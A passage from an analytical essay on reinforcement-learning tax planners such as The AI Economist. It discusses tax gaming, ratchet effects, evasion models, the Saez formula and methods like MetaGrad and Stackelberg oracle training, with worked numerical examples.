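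A planner that resets taxes each year could create the same incentive. Suppose the tax rate is 20 per cent in the first year, and the planner raises it to 50 per cent in the second if first-year income reaches 100 coins. An agent that earns 100 in both years pays 70 in tax and keeps 130. If it earns only 90 in the first year and 100 in the second, the rate stays at 20 per cent, and it pays 38 and keeps 152. Gaming left total income unchanged in the simple examples above, but here the economy loses the 10 coins of output that the agent gave up to avoid the higher rate.

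| | Income earned | Income the planner sees | Source of the gain | In the AI Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax gaming | Same total, unevenly timed | All of it | More income at low marginal rates | Observed |
| Ratchet effect | Less in some years | All of it | Lower rates in later years | Possible in principle |
| Tax evasion | Same total | Only part of it | No tax on the hidden part, unless an audit finds it | Impossible |

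A ratchet effect is possible in The AI Economist because the planner sees each agent's income from the previous year before it resets the tax rates. All four agents face the same tax schedule, but a higher rate on income between 204 and 510 coins is in practice a tax on the strongest builder. That builder therefore has a reason to care how its income will affect the next year's rates.

Zheng and colleagues don't test for this in the main text of the journal paper, and their measure of gaming would not reveal it. In the example above, the agent that holds back earns 90 coins one year and 100 the next, and pays 38 in total tax. It would also have paid 38 if it had earned 95 each year at the rates that actually applied. The comparison with smoothed income shows no saving because the agent gained by preventing a tax increase, which therefore never appears in the data.

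The ratchet effect was probably weak in these experiments. It depends on the planner's uncertainty about what people can earn, and the four-agent economy has the same four building skills in every episode. After a billion steps of training, the planner can account for an agent able to earn 22 coins from a house without first observing a large income. The incentive to hold back income is weaker still under the Saez formula. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the 30,000 most recent incomes (750 episodes' worth), so one agent earning less in one year would hardly have changed the estimate. The uneven incomes under that formula are therefore much more likely to be gaming than a ratchet effect.

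A direct test would be to train two planners, one that sees individual incomes and one that doesn't, and check whether strong builders earn less in the early years under the planner that sees incomes. Looking only for a jump in income in the final year, when there are no later rates to influence, would be less reliable because agents have other reasons to turn their materials into coins before an episode ends.

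### Simulators that claim to show evasion

The AI Economist rules out tax evasion, but researchers have reported it in other simulators. One needs to check what the taxpayers in those simulators can do.

*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a much larger economy, with up to 10,000 households that learn how much to work and save while a government learns to set taxes on income and wealth. It compares households that act at random, households that follow a conventional economic rule, and households trained by reinforcement learning, all in the same environment. The trained households paid the least tax and had by far the highest utility. Mi and colleagues call this "tax evasion behavior", although their introduction calls it tax avoidance.

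The trained households in TaxAI paid less tax because they worked and consumed less, which isn't evasion in the usual sense. A household chooses only what share of its money to save and how many hours to work, and the simulation calculates its tax from its true income and wealth, so it cannot conceal anything. Working and consuming less is the ordinary response to taxation that economists measure with the elasticity, but some of it may have nothing to do with tax. The households' utility falls as their hours rise, so they might have chosen short hours in an untaxed economy too. Finding out would require comparing the same trained households with and without the tax.

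A better candidate for a loophole in TaxAI is how the richest tenth of households behaved when the government was trying to maximise economic growth. Early in training, the government raised taxes on income and wealth, and these households worked more and consumed less to protect their wealth. Later they worked fewer hours and spent far more, even though their wealth shrank. In the final tests, the government took roughly a fifth of their wealth each year through the wealth tax, while it taxed consumption at 6.5 per cent. Spending money was one way to keep it from being taxed as wealth every year. Mi and colleagues explain the change as households maximising their utility, but they don't separate the effect of the wealth tax from the enjoyment of spending.

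The Gather-Trade-Build trick of bunching income would work badly in TaxAI. The disutility of work there rises with the cube of hours, so doing two years' work in one year is four times as burdensome as spreading it evenly over both. The government can also choose an income tax whose marginal rates rise smoothly with income, and under such a tax bunching increases the total tax owed.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) extends TaxAI with a universal basic income that the government learns to set along with its taxes, while households still choose their consumption, savings and labour. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) has several governments, each with its own households, competing for capital. This competition could give taxpayers another legal way to lower their tax, if they can move their money to where rates are lower.

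### A firm that can hide its profits

Real evasion appears in an older and simpler model. In *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms*, Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael (2018) trained a single firm to decide each year what share of its profit to conceal. They based the rules on the Greek tax system. The firm owes 24 per cent of its profit in tax and faces a 5 per cent audit rate, and an audit can go back five years. If an audit catches it, the firm pays the missing tax plus a penalty, which is 14.4 per cent of that tax for each year that has passed if it pays promptly. The government occasionally offers an amnesty, in which the firm can pay a small fee to close its past returns to audit.

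These rules make hiding profit worthwhile on average. Suppose the firm conceals enough to avoid 100 euros of tax, and the chance of an audit is 5 per cent in each of the next five years. It has about a 23 per cent chance of being caught. Its expected repayment, including penalties, is about 32 euros, so it gains about 68 euros on average. A firm that cares only about its average profit should therefore hide as much as it can. The trained firm learned to do that, matching the optimal solution that Goumagias and colleagues knew from earlier work.

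The results change when the firm dislikes risk, because a large bill after an audit then matters more to it than saving the same amount. Goumagias and colleagues had no exact solution for this case, so they used reinforcement learning. The share of profit the firm concealed depended strongly on how often it could expect an amnesty.

| Amnesty | Average share of profit hidden by the risk-averse firm |
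|---|---|
| Never | 29% |
| 20% chance each year | 40% |
| Every five years | 43% |
| Always | 100% |

Goumagias and colleagues chose the firm's level of risk aversion to make the model reproduce a published estimate of evasion in Greece, so the figure of 40 per cent is not a prediction. The differences between the rows are more informative, because only the amnesty changes from row to row.

The last row shows a loophole in the rules themselves. The amnesty fee is 2.3 per cent of a year's revenue for each year it covers. If the government offers it every year, the firm can hide everything, pay the fee and never face an audit, which cuts its tax from 24 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Even an occasional amnesty encourages evasion, because it shortens the time the firm is at risk. Goumagias and colleagues conclude that the government would collect the most revenue by never offering one.

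The firm also varied how much it hid depending on circumstances such as how long it had gone without an audit. This gave it higher utility than hiding any fixed share would have, except when the amnesty was always available, in which case hiding everything was best. But the government in this model doesn't learn, and it keeps the same tax rate, audit rate and penalties however much the firm hides, so the firm can settle on a strategy. A planner that noticed the missing revenue could audit more often or withdraw the amnesty, and the firm would then have to learn again.

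## Did the planner close the loopholes or accept them?

In the four-agent economy, the planner left the main loophole open. By the end of training, its average rates were highest just below 160 coins of income and among the lowest above that, so a strong builder could still lower its tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next.

If anything, training made this more profitable. The planner's rate increases after the first 250 million steps widened the drop at 160 coins. They also widened a second drop, at 9.7 coins, but that one hardly matters because it can save an agent that skips a year less than 9.7 coins.

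The schedule limits gaming at the top. The rate rises again above 510 coins, so bunching saves less there, and incomes in that bracket were 92 per cent rarer than under the other tax systems. But the high top rate may not be a response to gaming, because both of the planner's objectives give the richest agent's coins little or no weight, which favours a high top rate anyway.

The planner resets the rates every year, so it could also have raised the rate on high incomes after a year in which the strongest builder earned little, just as the bunched income was due. The average rates don't show whether it learned to do this.

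The drop at 160 coins is unlikely to be specific to one run. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of learned schedules as the square root of the summed squared differences in rates. The median distance was 0.15 for two runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. If the differences were spread evenly over the seven brackets, each rate would differ by about 6 percentage points in the first case and 22 in the second.

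In some other economies the planner left less room for gaming. On the Split-World maps, the schedule depended on which agents started in the half with both wood and stone. When the objective was equality times productivity and the two strongest builders started there, the tax rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins was lower than the rates below 84. When they started in the other half, it was higher than those rates, which makes bunching less attractive. Zheng and colleagues say these economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. They measured gaming mainly in the four-agent economy, so it is unclear whether the agents gamed less where the rates rose.

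The planner's reward measures only social welfare, so the planner has a reason to close a loophole only if doing so raises welfare.

### What the gaming cost

In a supplementary analysis by Zheng and colleagues, gaming tended to rise with tax revenue under all the tax systems. The learned schedule lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still collected the most overall. It also had the most trade, and more trade was associated with more revenue, higher average income and more equality.

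These correlations would arise even if gaming only did harm, because when the strongest builder has a productive run, it has more income that can be taxed or moved between years.

The amount lost is also hard to interpret, because the comparison with smoothed income assumes that the agent would have earned just as much without the loophole. If the agent would have worked less, the comparison overstates the loss, and the loophole may even have raised revenue.

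### When a leak is worth keeping

A small example with the invented rates from the discussion of bunching shows how this can happen. The rates are 10 per cent up to 40 coins, 60 per cent from 40 to 160, and 10 per cent above that. Suppose a strong builder's utility over two years is the coins it keeps minus $X^2/800$, where $X$ is its total income in that time. Under a flat tax at rate $t$ it would earn $400(1-t)$ coins, so its elasticity is 1. If we ignore transfers, the builder's best choices are as follows.

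| Tax rule | Income over two years | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, then 10%, on each year's income | 360 | 96 |
| The same rates, on average income over the two years | 160 | 56 |
| 10% up to 40 coins, 60% on everything above | 160 | 56 |
| Flat 40% | 240 | 96 |

Under the first rule, the builder earns all 360 coins in one year and pays 96 in tax. If it earned 180 a year over two years, it would owe 156, so by the usual measure the gaming costs the government 60 coins. But without the loophole, the builder wouldn't earn 360 coins. Doing so would leave it with 204 after tax, only 100 more than if it earned 80 a year and paid 56 in total, and the extra labour would lower its utility by 130. It would therefore earn 80 a year, so closing the loophole would reduce tax revenue by 40 coins and output by 200.

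Raising the top rate to 60 per cent has the same effect. A flat tax of 40 per cent also removes the gain from bunching and collects the same 96 coins, but the builder earns a third less.

The flat tax is also worse for weaker agents. An agent that would earn 135 coins over two years at a constant 10 per cent rate stops at 80 coins under the leaky schedule, because the 60 per cent rate begins there, and keeps 72. Under the flat tax it earns 90 and keeps 54.

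All this depends on the builder responding strongly to the tax. If it earned 360 coins whatever the tax, taxing its average income would raise its tax bill from 96 coins to 156 with no loss of output, and the planner would have no reason to accept the loophole.

Some evidence suggests that the response in Gather-Trade-Build is strong and affects other agents. A higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the strongest builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the two weakest. Under the learned schedule, the weaker builders earned 9 per cent more from trading than under the other tax systems, and the strongest builder's net transfer to the other agents was 46 per cent larger. The strongest builder kept most of each coin it earned above 160 but paid heavy tax on the coins below.

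One could test whether the loophole was worth keeping by training a second planner that can never set a lower rate on a higher bracket. A mask like the one that caps rates early in training could enforce this, leaving 888,030 of the 1.8 billion schedules. The second planner would also have to keep its rates the same from year to year, since agents could otherwise move income into years with lower rates. If it achieved the same welfare as the original planner, the loophole did not improve welfare.

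### Averaging income over several years

Another remedy is to tax people on their average income over several years, so that timing makes no difference. Vickrey (1939) proposed this in *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes* to address the reverse of the builder's trick. When rates rise with income, people with fluctuating incomes pay more tax than people who earn the same total steadily. Vickrey noted that Wisconsin had already tried a form of averaging.

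*Should We Adopt William Vickrey’s Cumulative Averaging Income Tax System?* describes his fuller proposal, a tax on a person's average income over their lifetime so far. Applied to the builder, it would work like this. The builder earns 360 coins in the first year and pays 96. In the second year it earns nothing, so its average falls to 180 coins. Two years' tax on that average is 156, and the builder owes the remaining 60 even though it had no income that year. (If rates rose with income, it would get a refund instead.)

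The AI Economist's planner couldn't do this because it could only set rates for fixed brackets of a single year's income. Zheng and colleagues describe the learned policies as approximately optimal only within those options. A planner that could also average incomes should do at least as well, because it could choose not to. But as the table shows, averaging can backfire if the rates stay the same, so the planner would probably need to learn a different schedule.

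A few agents might get most of the benefit. According to the Tokyo Foundation, a 2017 survey by Gordon and Wen found that averaging usually brings small welfare gains but can bring large ones for high earners. In Gather-Trade-Build, the high earners are the ones who game the tax.

### How the Saez formula sets rates

The main standard of comparison for the learned schedule is the Saez formula, which gives the best marginal rate at each income $z$ in an economy where everyone makes one choice of how much to work:

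$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

Here $e(z)$ is the elasticity. $G(z)$ is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than $z$, scaled so that the population average is 1. $G(z)$ is below 1 when the government cares more about low earners. $a(z)$ compares the number of people who earn about $z$ with the number who earn more.

The formula comes from weighing the two effects of a small tax increase. Suppose the government raises the marginal rate by $d\tau$ on income between $z$ and $z+dz$. If $F(z)$ is the share of people who earn less than $z$, then a share $1-F(z)$ earn more, and each of them pays an extra $d\tau\,dz$. Taking a coin from them lowers welfare by $G(z)$, and sharing it equally among everyone raises welfare by 1, so the mechanical effect is a gain of $(1-G)(1-F)\,d\tau\,dz$.

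The behavioural effect comes from people whose income falls inside the band. They make up a share $f(z)\,dz$ of the population, where $f$ is the density of incomes. Each of them earns less by $e z\,d\tau/(1-\tau)$, and the government loses a share $\tau$ of that. At the best rate the gain and the loss are equal:

$$(1-G)(1-F) = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,e\,z f$$

Writing $a = zf/(1-F)$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the formula.

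Zheng and colleagues first checked their planner in the simplified economy described earlier, which fits these assumptions because its agents choose their hours once and never trade. The planner learned rates almost identical to those the formula gives, and the welfare difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training method can find the right answer where economists already know it.

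### Results against the other tax systems

In Gather-Trade-Build, where agents trade and earn over ten years, the planner did better than the formula. Zheng and colleagues compared the two in six economies, together with the federal schedule and an economy without tax. They used ten random seeds for each Open-Quadrant economy and five for each Split-World one, and averaged the last 3,000 episodes of every run. The learned schedules had the highest average welfare throughout. The Open-Quadrant gains over the Saez formula were:

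| Objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-income-weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

This table doesn't show that the planner was better at the second objective than at the first. Percentages of utility depend on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every agent's utility would change the 8 per cent without changing anything in the economy.

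The formula is also at a disadvantage in the second row's comparison. It maximises a weighted sum of utilities, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 preprint that it doesn't explicitly aim at equality times productivity. For the journal paper they tuned a single number, the elasticity, to get the formula's best score on each objective. The planner trained directly on the objective and could choose seven new rates each year.

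Part of the improvement came from equality, which in the four-agent economy was at least 9 per cent higher than under any other system. The untaxed economy was always the most productive and the least equal.

Of the taxes in these experiments, the federal schedule comes closest to closing the loophole, because its rates rise with income and never change. The learned schedules achieved significantly higher equality times productivity than the federal schedule in every case but one. The difference was not significant in Split-World-5,6, where the two middle-ranked builders start in the half with both materials.

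The federal schedule did worse than the Saez formula on inverse-income-weighted utility in every economy. It often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents, although its rates come from American law and weren't chosen to suit the simulation. Closing the timing loophole evidently doesn't have to hurt performance much. These results can't show how well a rising schedule would do if a planner chose its rates.

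### Why the measured elasticity works badly

The Saez formula needs a value for the elasticity, and the value that Zheng and colleagues measured was not the one that worked best. To measure it, they trained agents under a series of flat taxes and fitted a line to the results:

$$\log Z = e\,\log(1-\tau) + \log Z_0$$

where $Z$ is the agents' total income and $Z_0$ is what it would be without tax. The slope, which is the elasticity, was about 0.87. They then tried a range of assumed elasticities in the formula and trained agents under each. Welfare was highest at an elasticity of about 3, on both objectives, and they used values tuned in this way for the comparisons above.

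The choice of elasticity greatly affects the tax rates. If $G$ is 0.4 and $a$ is 1, for example, the formula gives a rate of 41 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87, and 17 per cent with an elasticity of 3.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to trade. The formula assumes that a tax on one person changes only that person's income, but in the simulation a tax on the strongest builder also lowers the weaker agents' income. Assuming a high elasticity partly makes up for this omission by lowering the recommended rates.

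The 2020 experiments showed a similar pattern. Under the Saez formula, the weaker agents gathered fewer materials than under the learned schedule, and the strongest builder gathered more for itself. In a blog post that year, Zheng and colleagues wrote that the extra gathering made that builder less productive.

Trade is a plausible explanation, but only through its effect on how income is distributed. The regression uses total income, so it already includes any effect of trade on total output. If the builder spends ten coins less on wood, the gatherers' income falls by ten, the builder's rises by ten, and the total stays the same. Welfare still falls, because it gives more weight to the gatherers' income.

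Tax gaming could also explain part of the gap. Agents can't save tax by shifting income between years under a flat tax, so the regression contains no gaming, but they can under the formula's falling rates. A higher assumed elasticity brings the rates closer together, which leaves less to gain from bunching. For instance, the formula might set rates of 63 and 36 per cent on two brackets with an elasticity of 0.87, but 33 and 14 per cent with an elasticity of 3.

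In the 2021 preprint, Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap "in significant part" to interactions between agents, and the journal paper calls these interactions a key factor. Neither version separates the effect of the interactions from that of gaming. Repeating both measurements in an economy without trade would help, since the gap should mostly disappear if trade is the cause. Until then, it is safer to treat the value 3 as a setting that compensates for whatever the formula leaves out than as a measure of how strongly the agents respond to tax.

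### The 16 per cent claim

The project's best-known result is larger than any in the journal paper. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported that their planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity in the four-agent economy. Compared with no tax, equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower, so their product was about 31 per cent higher.

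MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that the learned policy was "16% fairer" than a leading progressive tax framework. "Progressive" is misleading because the framework's rates mostly fell with income in this simulation. The 16% is therefore a gain over another schedule that agents could game.

The later figure for the same objective and number of agents is 12 per cent, perhaps partly because the baseline was stronger. In 2020, the formula used an elasticity that the program re-estimated by regression at the start of each tax year. For the journal paper, Zheng and colleagues tuned the elasticity for welfare, and the tuned value did better than a regression estimate, so the 2020 baseline was probably weaker than it could have been.

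But the economy and the training had changed too. The later planner trained for more than twice as long and no longer received the map as input. The agents' starting positions were random in 2020 but depended on skill in the later version. The 2020 regression also used individual incomes under changing tax brackets, so its estimate may have differed from the 0.87 that Zheng and colleagues later found with flat taxes. Any of these changes could have moved the result by a few percentage points in either direction.

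## Does a planner do better if it anticipates how agents will learn?

The AI Economist's planner learns by trial and error and never calculates how its taxes will change what the agents learn. Other researchers have built planners that calculate the agents' learning, or that face agents already trained to respond to any rule. In small games, these methods succeed where a planner that simply learns alongside the agents fails, but the evidence that they help in setting taxes is weaker.

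### Two parts of a rule's effect

Let $\phi$ stand for the planner's settings, such as its tax rates, and $\theta_i$ for the parameters of agent $i$'s network, which determine how the agent behaves. A small change in the planner's settings changes social welfare $W$ by

$$\frac{dW}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial W}{\partial \phi} + \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{d\phi}$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the rule, with the agents' networks held fixed. The second is the effect of what the agents learn from the new rule. In the earlier flat-tax example, the planner wants revenue and a worker's labour $l$ changes only through learning, so the first term is $l$ and the second is $-t$. The planner that raised the rate to 100 per cent took only the first term into account.

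Which term an agent's reaction belongs to depends on what the agent can already do. If it has already learned to respond to the tax rate it observes, as the AI Economist's agents do under random taxes, it reacts without any change in its network, so its reaction is part of the first term.

| Method | Reactions the agents have already learned | Reactions they have yet to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Train both sides together | Show up in the planner's reward | Missing from the planner's update |
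| Differentiate through the agents' updates | Show up in the planner's reward | Calculated for the next update or next few |
| Train the agents in advance | Show up in the planner's reward | None, if the training worked |

### Differentiating through the agents' updates

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates the second term with the chain rule. The formula for an agent's update includes its reward, which includes the planner's incentive, so the planner can differentiate the agent's new parameters with respect to the incentive. In each round of the paper's method, MetaGrad, the agents act under the current incentives and update their networks once. They then act again, and the planner uses this second batch to judge whether the change in the agents helped. The agents learn from the same batch in the next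 round, so the planner's check needs no extra experience.

The clearest test is a small game called Escape Room. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door works only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The planner can add up to 2 to an agent's reward for any action, but whatever it adds is subtracted from the total. With five agents, two of them at the lever, the best possible total is about 26, which is 30 for the three that leave, minus 2 for pulling the lever and just over 2 for the incentives. MetaGrad reached this total, and it also reached the best total of about 40 with ten agents, five of them at the lever.

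Joint training failed in seven of eight runs, and the successful run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. The agents in Escape Room don't observe the incentives before they act, so they can respond only by learning. Within one episode, paying an agent to pull the lever costs the planner something but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. By the time the agents have learned to pull it, the planner's algorithm no longer connects their behaviour with the payments that caused it.

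Yang and colleagues found the same contrast in Cleanup, where agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears away waste. MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while another collected the apples. Under joint training, the agents cleaned occasionally but mostly competed for apples, and welfare stayed low.

### The comparison in Gather-Trade-Build

The same paper also tests MetaGrad on a smaller version of Gather-Trade-Build, with a 15-by-15 map and episodes of 100 steps instead of 1,000. Without a curriculum, MetaGrad achieved higher equality times productivity than either joint training or the federal schedule. Equality was lower than under the federal schedule, but the agents gathered, built and traded more. Even the less skilled agents had higher incomes before and after redistribution, because they sold more to the others.

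When all the methods started from agents trained without taxes, MetaGrad again did better than joint training. It also beat the federal schedule in three of its four runs, but in the fourth, welfare suddenly dropped after about 150,000 episodes. Joint training didn't beat the federal schedule, which contradicts what Zheng and colleagues found for the AI Economist.

Yang and colleagues suspect that introducing a planner suddenly did more harm than good, and that the curriculum's settings are hard to tune. The length of training may matter as much. They trained for 200,000 episodes, or 20 million steps, whereas the 2020 version of the AI Economist trained its planner on 400 million samples. They lifted the cap on tax rates within 800,000 steps, compared with 54 million samples in the original. A smaller economy may need less training, but these runs may have been too short to test joint training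 fairly. The results show that MetaGrad learns faster and can do without a curriculum, but not that it would still be ahead after a run as long as the AI Economist's.

The gap between the methods was also much narrower in Gather-Trade-Build than in Escape Room. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because agents in Gather-Trade-Build can earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always gets some feedback. In Escape Room, an incentive below the threshold has no effect.

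### How far ahead does the planner have to look?

MetaGrad looks only one update ahead. Yang and colleagues argue that the planner doesn't need to know the agents' best response at every intermediate stage, because only the final outcome matters. The flat-tax example suggests that looking too few updates ahead can also worsen the final outcome. Suppose the worker moves a tenth of the way towards its best response at each update, and the planner counts only the updates it looks ahead to.

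| Updates the planner looks ahead | Share of the worker's response it counts | Rate at which it stops | Revenue once the worker adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 0.25 |

A planner that looks one update ahead behaves as if the elasticity were 0.1 instead of 1. It correctly predicts the direction of the worker's response but greatly underestimates its size.

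MetaGrad is more complex but has a similar weakness. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues gave the cost of incentives its own learning rate, about 13 times smaller than the rate for the benefits. In effect, they balanced the two terms by tuning, because one update isn't enough to tell how large the eventual benefit will be.

In one of the tax runs that began with trained agents, the planner quickly raised welfare by taxing skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal. Welfare peaked at around episode 1,300, but the agents then learned that high earnings weren't worth the effort, and activity fell to its lowest level near episode 8,900. The planner changed its rates, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000. Although this planner anticipated learning, it at first made the same mistake as a planner that doesn't.

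MetaGrad also needs a lot of information. It uses the agents' network parameters and gradients, and in the tax economy it repeats the whole calculation from tax rate to agent utility. The planner's network doesn't observe the agents' skills or utility functions, but its training method uses the utility functions. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the true parameters with models that imitate the agents' observed behaviour. Such a model can match current behaviour and still be wrong about how that behaviour will change, which the second term needs to predict. In the flat-tax example, a planner that assumed double the true response would stop raising the tax rate at 33 per cent and collect 0.22 instead of 0.25.

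### Training the agents to respond to any rule

In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) model the problem as a Stackelberg game, with the planner as leader and the agents as followers. They prove that the leader's best solution is an equilibrium of that game if, during training, the followers reach their best response to every rule the leader tries and the leader is scored only on play against that response.

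By their account, the AI Economist doesn't fully meet either condition. Its agents don't finish learning before the planner changes the rates, and its planner seems to collect reward while the agents are still learning. By the same account, MetaGrad also falls short. The learned tax schedules may still be good, but they aren't guaranteed to be the best a planner could commit to.

One obvious remedy is to have the followers switch to their best response immediately. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can then fail. Their example is a repeated game in which each side either cooperates or defects, with these rewards for the leader in each round:

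| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0 | −2 |
| Leader defects | −1 | −3 |

The follower gains from defecting in any single round, so it cooperates only if the leader will retaliate. The leader's best rule is therefore to cooperate first and then copy the follower's last move. The follower always cooperates against that rule, so the leader never experiences a defection and can't learn what retaliation is worth. The follower always defects under any other rule, and the leader finds that retaliating brings −3 while cooperating brings −2. The leader therefore learns not to retaliate, even though its best rule requires it.

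A tax planner could run into the same problem. Suppose it threatened to raise rates after any year in which agents bunched their income. If the threat worked, the planner would get no experience of carrying it out. If the threat failed, the planner would experience only the downside of carrying it out.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes solve this by asking the leader questions at the start of each episode, such as what it would do if the follower had just defected. The leader receives no reward for its answers, but they count as actions in the episode, so the learning algorithm can connect the answer "retaliate" with the cooperation that follows.

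Training has two phases. In the first, a follower plays against random rules, and its network receives the leader's answers along with its usual observations. It learns to respond well to whatever rule the answers describe. In the second phase, the follower's network stays fixed and only the leader learns. The follower now adapts to the leader's rule entirely within the episode, so the leader doesn't need to differentiate through any follower's learning.

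On 12 standard two-player games, each repeated for ten rounds, this method reached or came very close to the best possible result in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. An earlier method by Balaguer and colleagues did about as well after 1.28 billion steps, but Gerstgrasser and Parkes took that figure from a chart of final results, so the earlier method may have needed fewer steps. A fairer comparison is with a method by Brero and colleagues, which Gerstgrasser and Parkes ran themselves. That method retrains the follower for every new rule and needed at least 500,000 steps. In most of the harder games, it was still well short of the best result after 2 million.

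They also tried the method on a version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which one player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other, who scores ten times as much for each hit. When the seller led, it learned to charge a price that took nearly all the gains from trade, whereas a leading buyer learned to refuse anything but a low price and took the gains itself. The game was otherwise the same, so the difference came from which player committed first.

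### Where advance training goes wrong

In the repeated games, a leader can face only five situations, so its responses to those five describe its rule completely. A single tax schedule, with seven rates, would be almost as easy to describe. But the AI Economist's planner resets its rates every year according to what it observes, and no short list of questions could cover every state of the economy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes call the AI Economist's curriculum a rudimentary form of their own method.

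The leader's answers must also match what it later does. In one experiment, Gerstgrasser and Parkes let the leader's network distinguish questions from real play. The leader learned to answer as if it would copy the follower's moves, which led the follower to cooperate, and then the leader defected throughout the game. The leader's reward went up, but the follower was no longer responding to the rule the leader actually followed. A government that announced one tax and charged another would get the same short-lived gain.

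Two further experiments test seemingly harmless shortcuts. In the first, the leader collected reward while the follower was still learning. This gave it a reason to prefer a rule the follower could learn quickly over one that would be better in the end, and it no longer found the right rule reliably. Gerstgrasser and Parkes point out that a designer might want this if the adjustment period matters in its own right. For taxes it probably does, since people have to live through it.

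In the second, the follower kept what it had learned each time the leader changed its rule. This should save time, but in a simple coordination game both players could get stuck on the outcome the follower preferred. The AI Economist's agents also carry their learning forward, so its planner could in principle settle on a tax schedule that suits the behavior they learned under earlier ones.

The method doesn't need the agents' parameters once they are trained, but it does need simulated agents with the right goals. If real people have different goals, the planner will have optimised against the wrong response. Researchers can at least check whether the simulated agents have finished learning. Gerstgrasser and Parkes froze each trained leader and trained the follower for 50 more rounds, and the follower didn't improve except in the experiments they had designed to fail. The same check on a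 tax planner would show whether its agents could still gain by changing their behaviour.

### The slower side leads

Relative speed can determine which side leads, whatever the designer intended. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker that scores people, for instance to decide on loans, while those people adjust their data to get a better score. If the decision-maker rarely changes its rule, people have time to adapt to it, so the decision-maker leads. If it retrains within hours and people adapt once a week, they learn to choose whatever data brings the best reaction from the next version of the rule, which makes them the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the app would raise its prices, then logged back on.

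In some problems both sides prefer this reversed order. For example, in a simplified case of their linear model, a score truly predicts an outcome with a weight of 1, and everyone can inflate their score by up to 2 units.

| | Decision-maker leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of the score | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the rule gives the score | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| People's gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
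| Decision-maker's loss, beyond random noise | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When people lead, they limit how much they inflate their data, because more inflation would make the decision-maker give the score less weight. This version depends on the decision rule having no constant term, because a constant term would let the decision-maker subtract the inflation that everyone has in common. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when people lead in a logistic model, where only people with a negative true outcome can inflate their data. In simulations of that model, both sides often did strictly better.

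The flat-tax example gives the opposite result. If the worker leads, it does no work, because it knows that a revenue-seeking planner will respond to any amount of labour with a 100 per cent tax rate. Both sides then get nothing. If the planner leads and commits to 50 per cent, it collects 0.25 and the worker's utility is 0.125. A tax planner therefore has good reason to move slowly. If it moves quickly, it also risks the ratchet effect, in which agents earn less now to keep later rates down.

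Agents can lead only if their behaviour noticeably affects the planner. Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as a single player, but one taxpayer among millions can't change a tax schedule alone. The drivers had to coordinate to have an effect. In an economy of four agents, the strongest builder might have enough influence on its own.

Even a planner that moves slowly also needs to let the agents adjust to a new rate before scoring it. Zrnic and colleagues' slow decision-maker tries a slightly altered rule, lets people adapt, then measures its loss and moves towards whatever worked better. With the worker, rates of 45 and 55 per cent would both bring in 0.2475 after adjustment, so the planner would have no reason to leave 50. This procedure estimates both terms of the derivative together and requires no knowledge of how the agents learn, apart from how long they take. But it is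 slow, because under Zrnic and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes a well-behaved loss, halving the bound on average error takes 16 times as many trials.

Zrnic and colleagues' results also assume that one side adapts much faster than the other and that the agents' pace is fixed. If both sides could choose their pace and both wanted to lead, each might wait for the other, and they note that nothing might happen.

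Differences in speed also complicate the comparison between MetaGrad and joint training, because Yang and colleagues tuned each method separately. In the tax runs without a curriculum, the agents' learning rate was about 180 times the planner's under MetaGrad, but half the planner's under joint training. The pattern reversed with the curriculum, where the planner's learning rate was about 19 times the agents' under MetaGrad and about a seventh of the agents' under joint training. Learning rates are only a rough guide to speed, and joint training did worse both times, so speed can't explain the whole difference. But MetaGrad's advantage without a curriculum may come partly from a planner that changed its tax rates slowly.

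### Agents the planner has never met

All these planners train against agents much like the ones they will face. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the agent is unfamiliar. Its planner tries to steer a single agent towards one of ten options over 200 steps. It can make that option more rewarding and the others less so, at a cost. It observes the agent's choices but not its underlying rewards or its learning algorithm.

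MERMAIDE combines a network that predicts the agent's next choice with a planner trained by meta-learning. In meta-learning, the planner's network trains on many different agents to find a starting point from which it can adapt to a new agent with little practice. At test time, the planner gets one practice episode or none.

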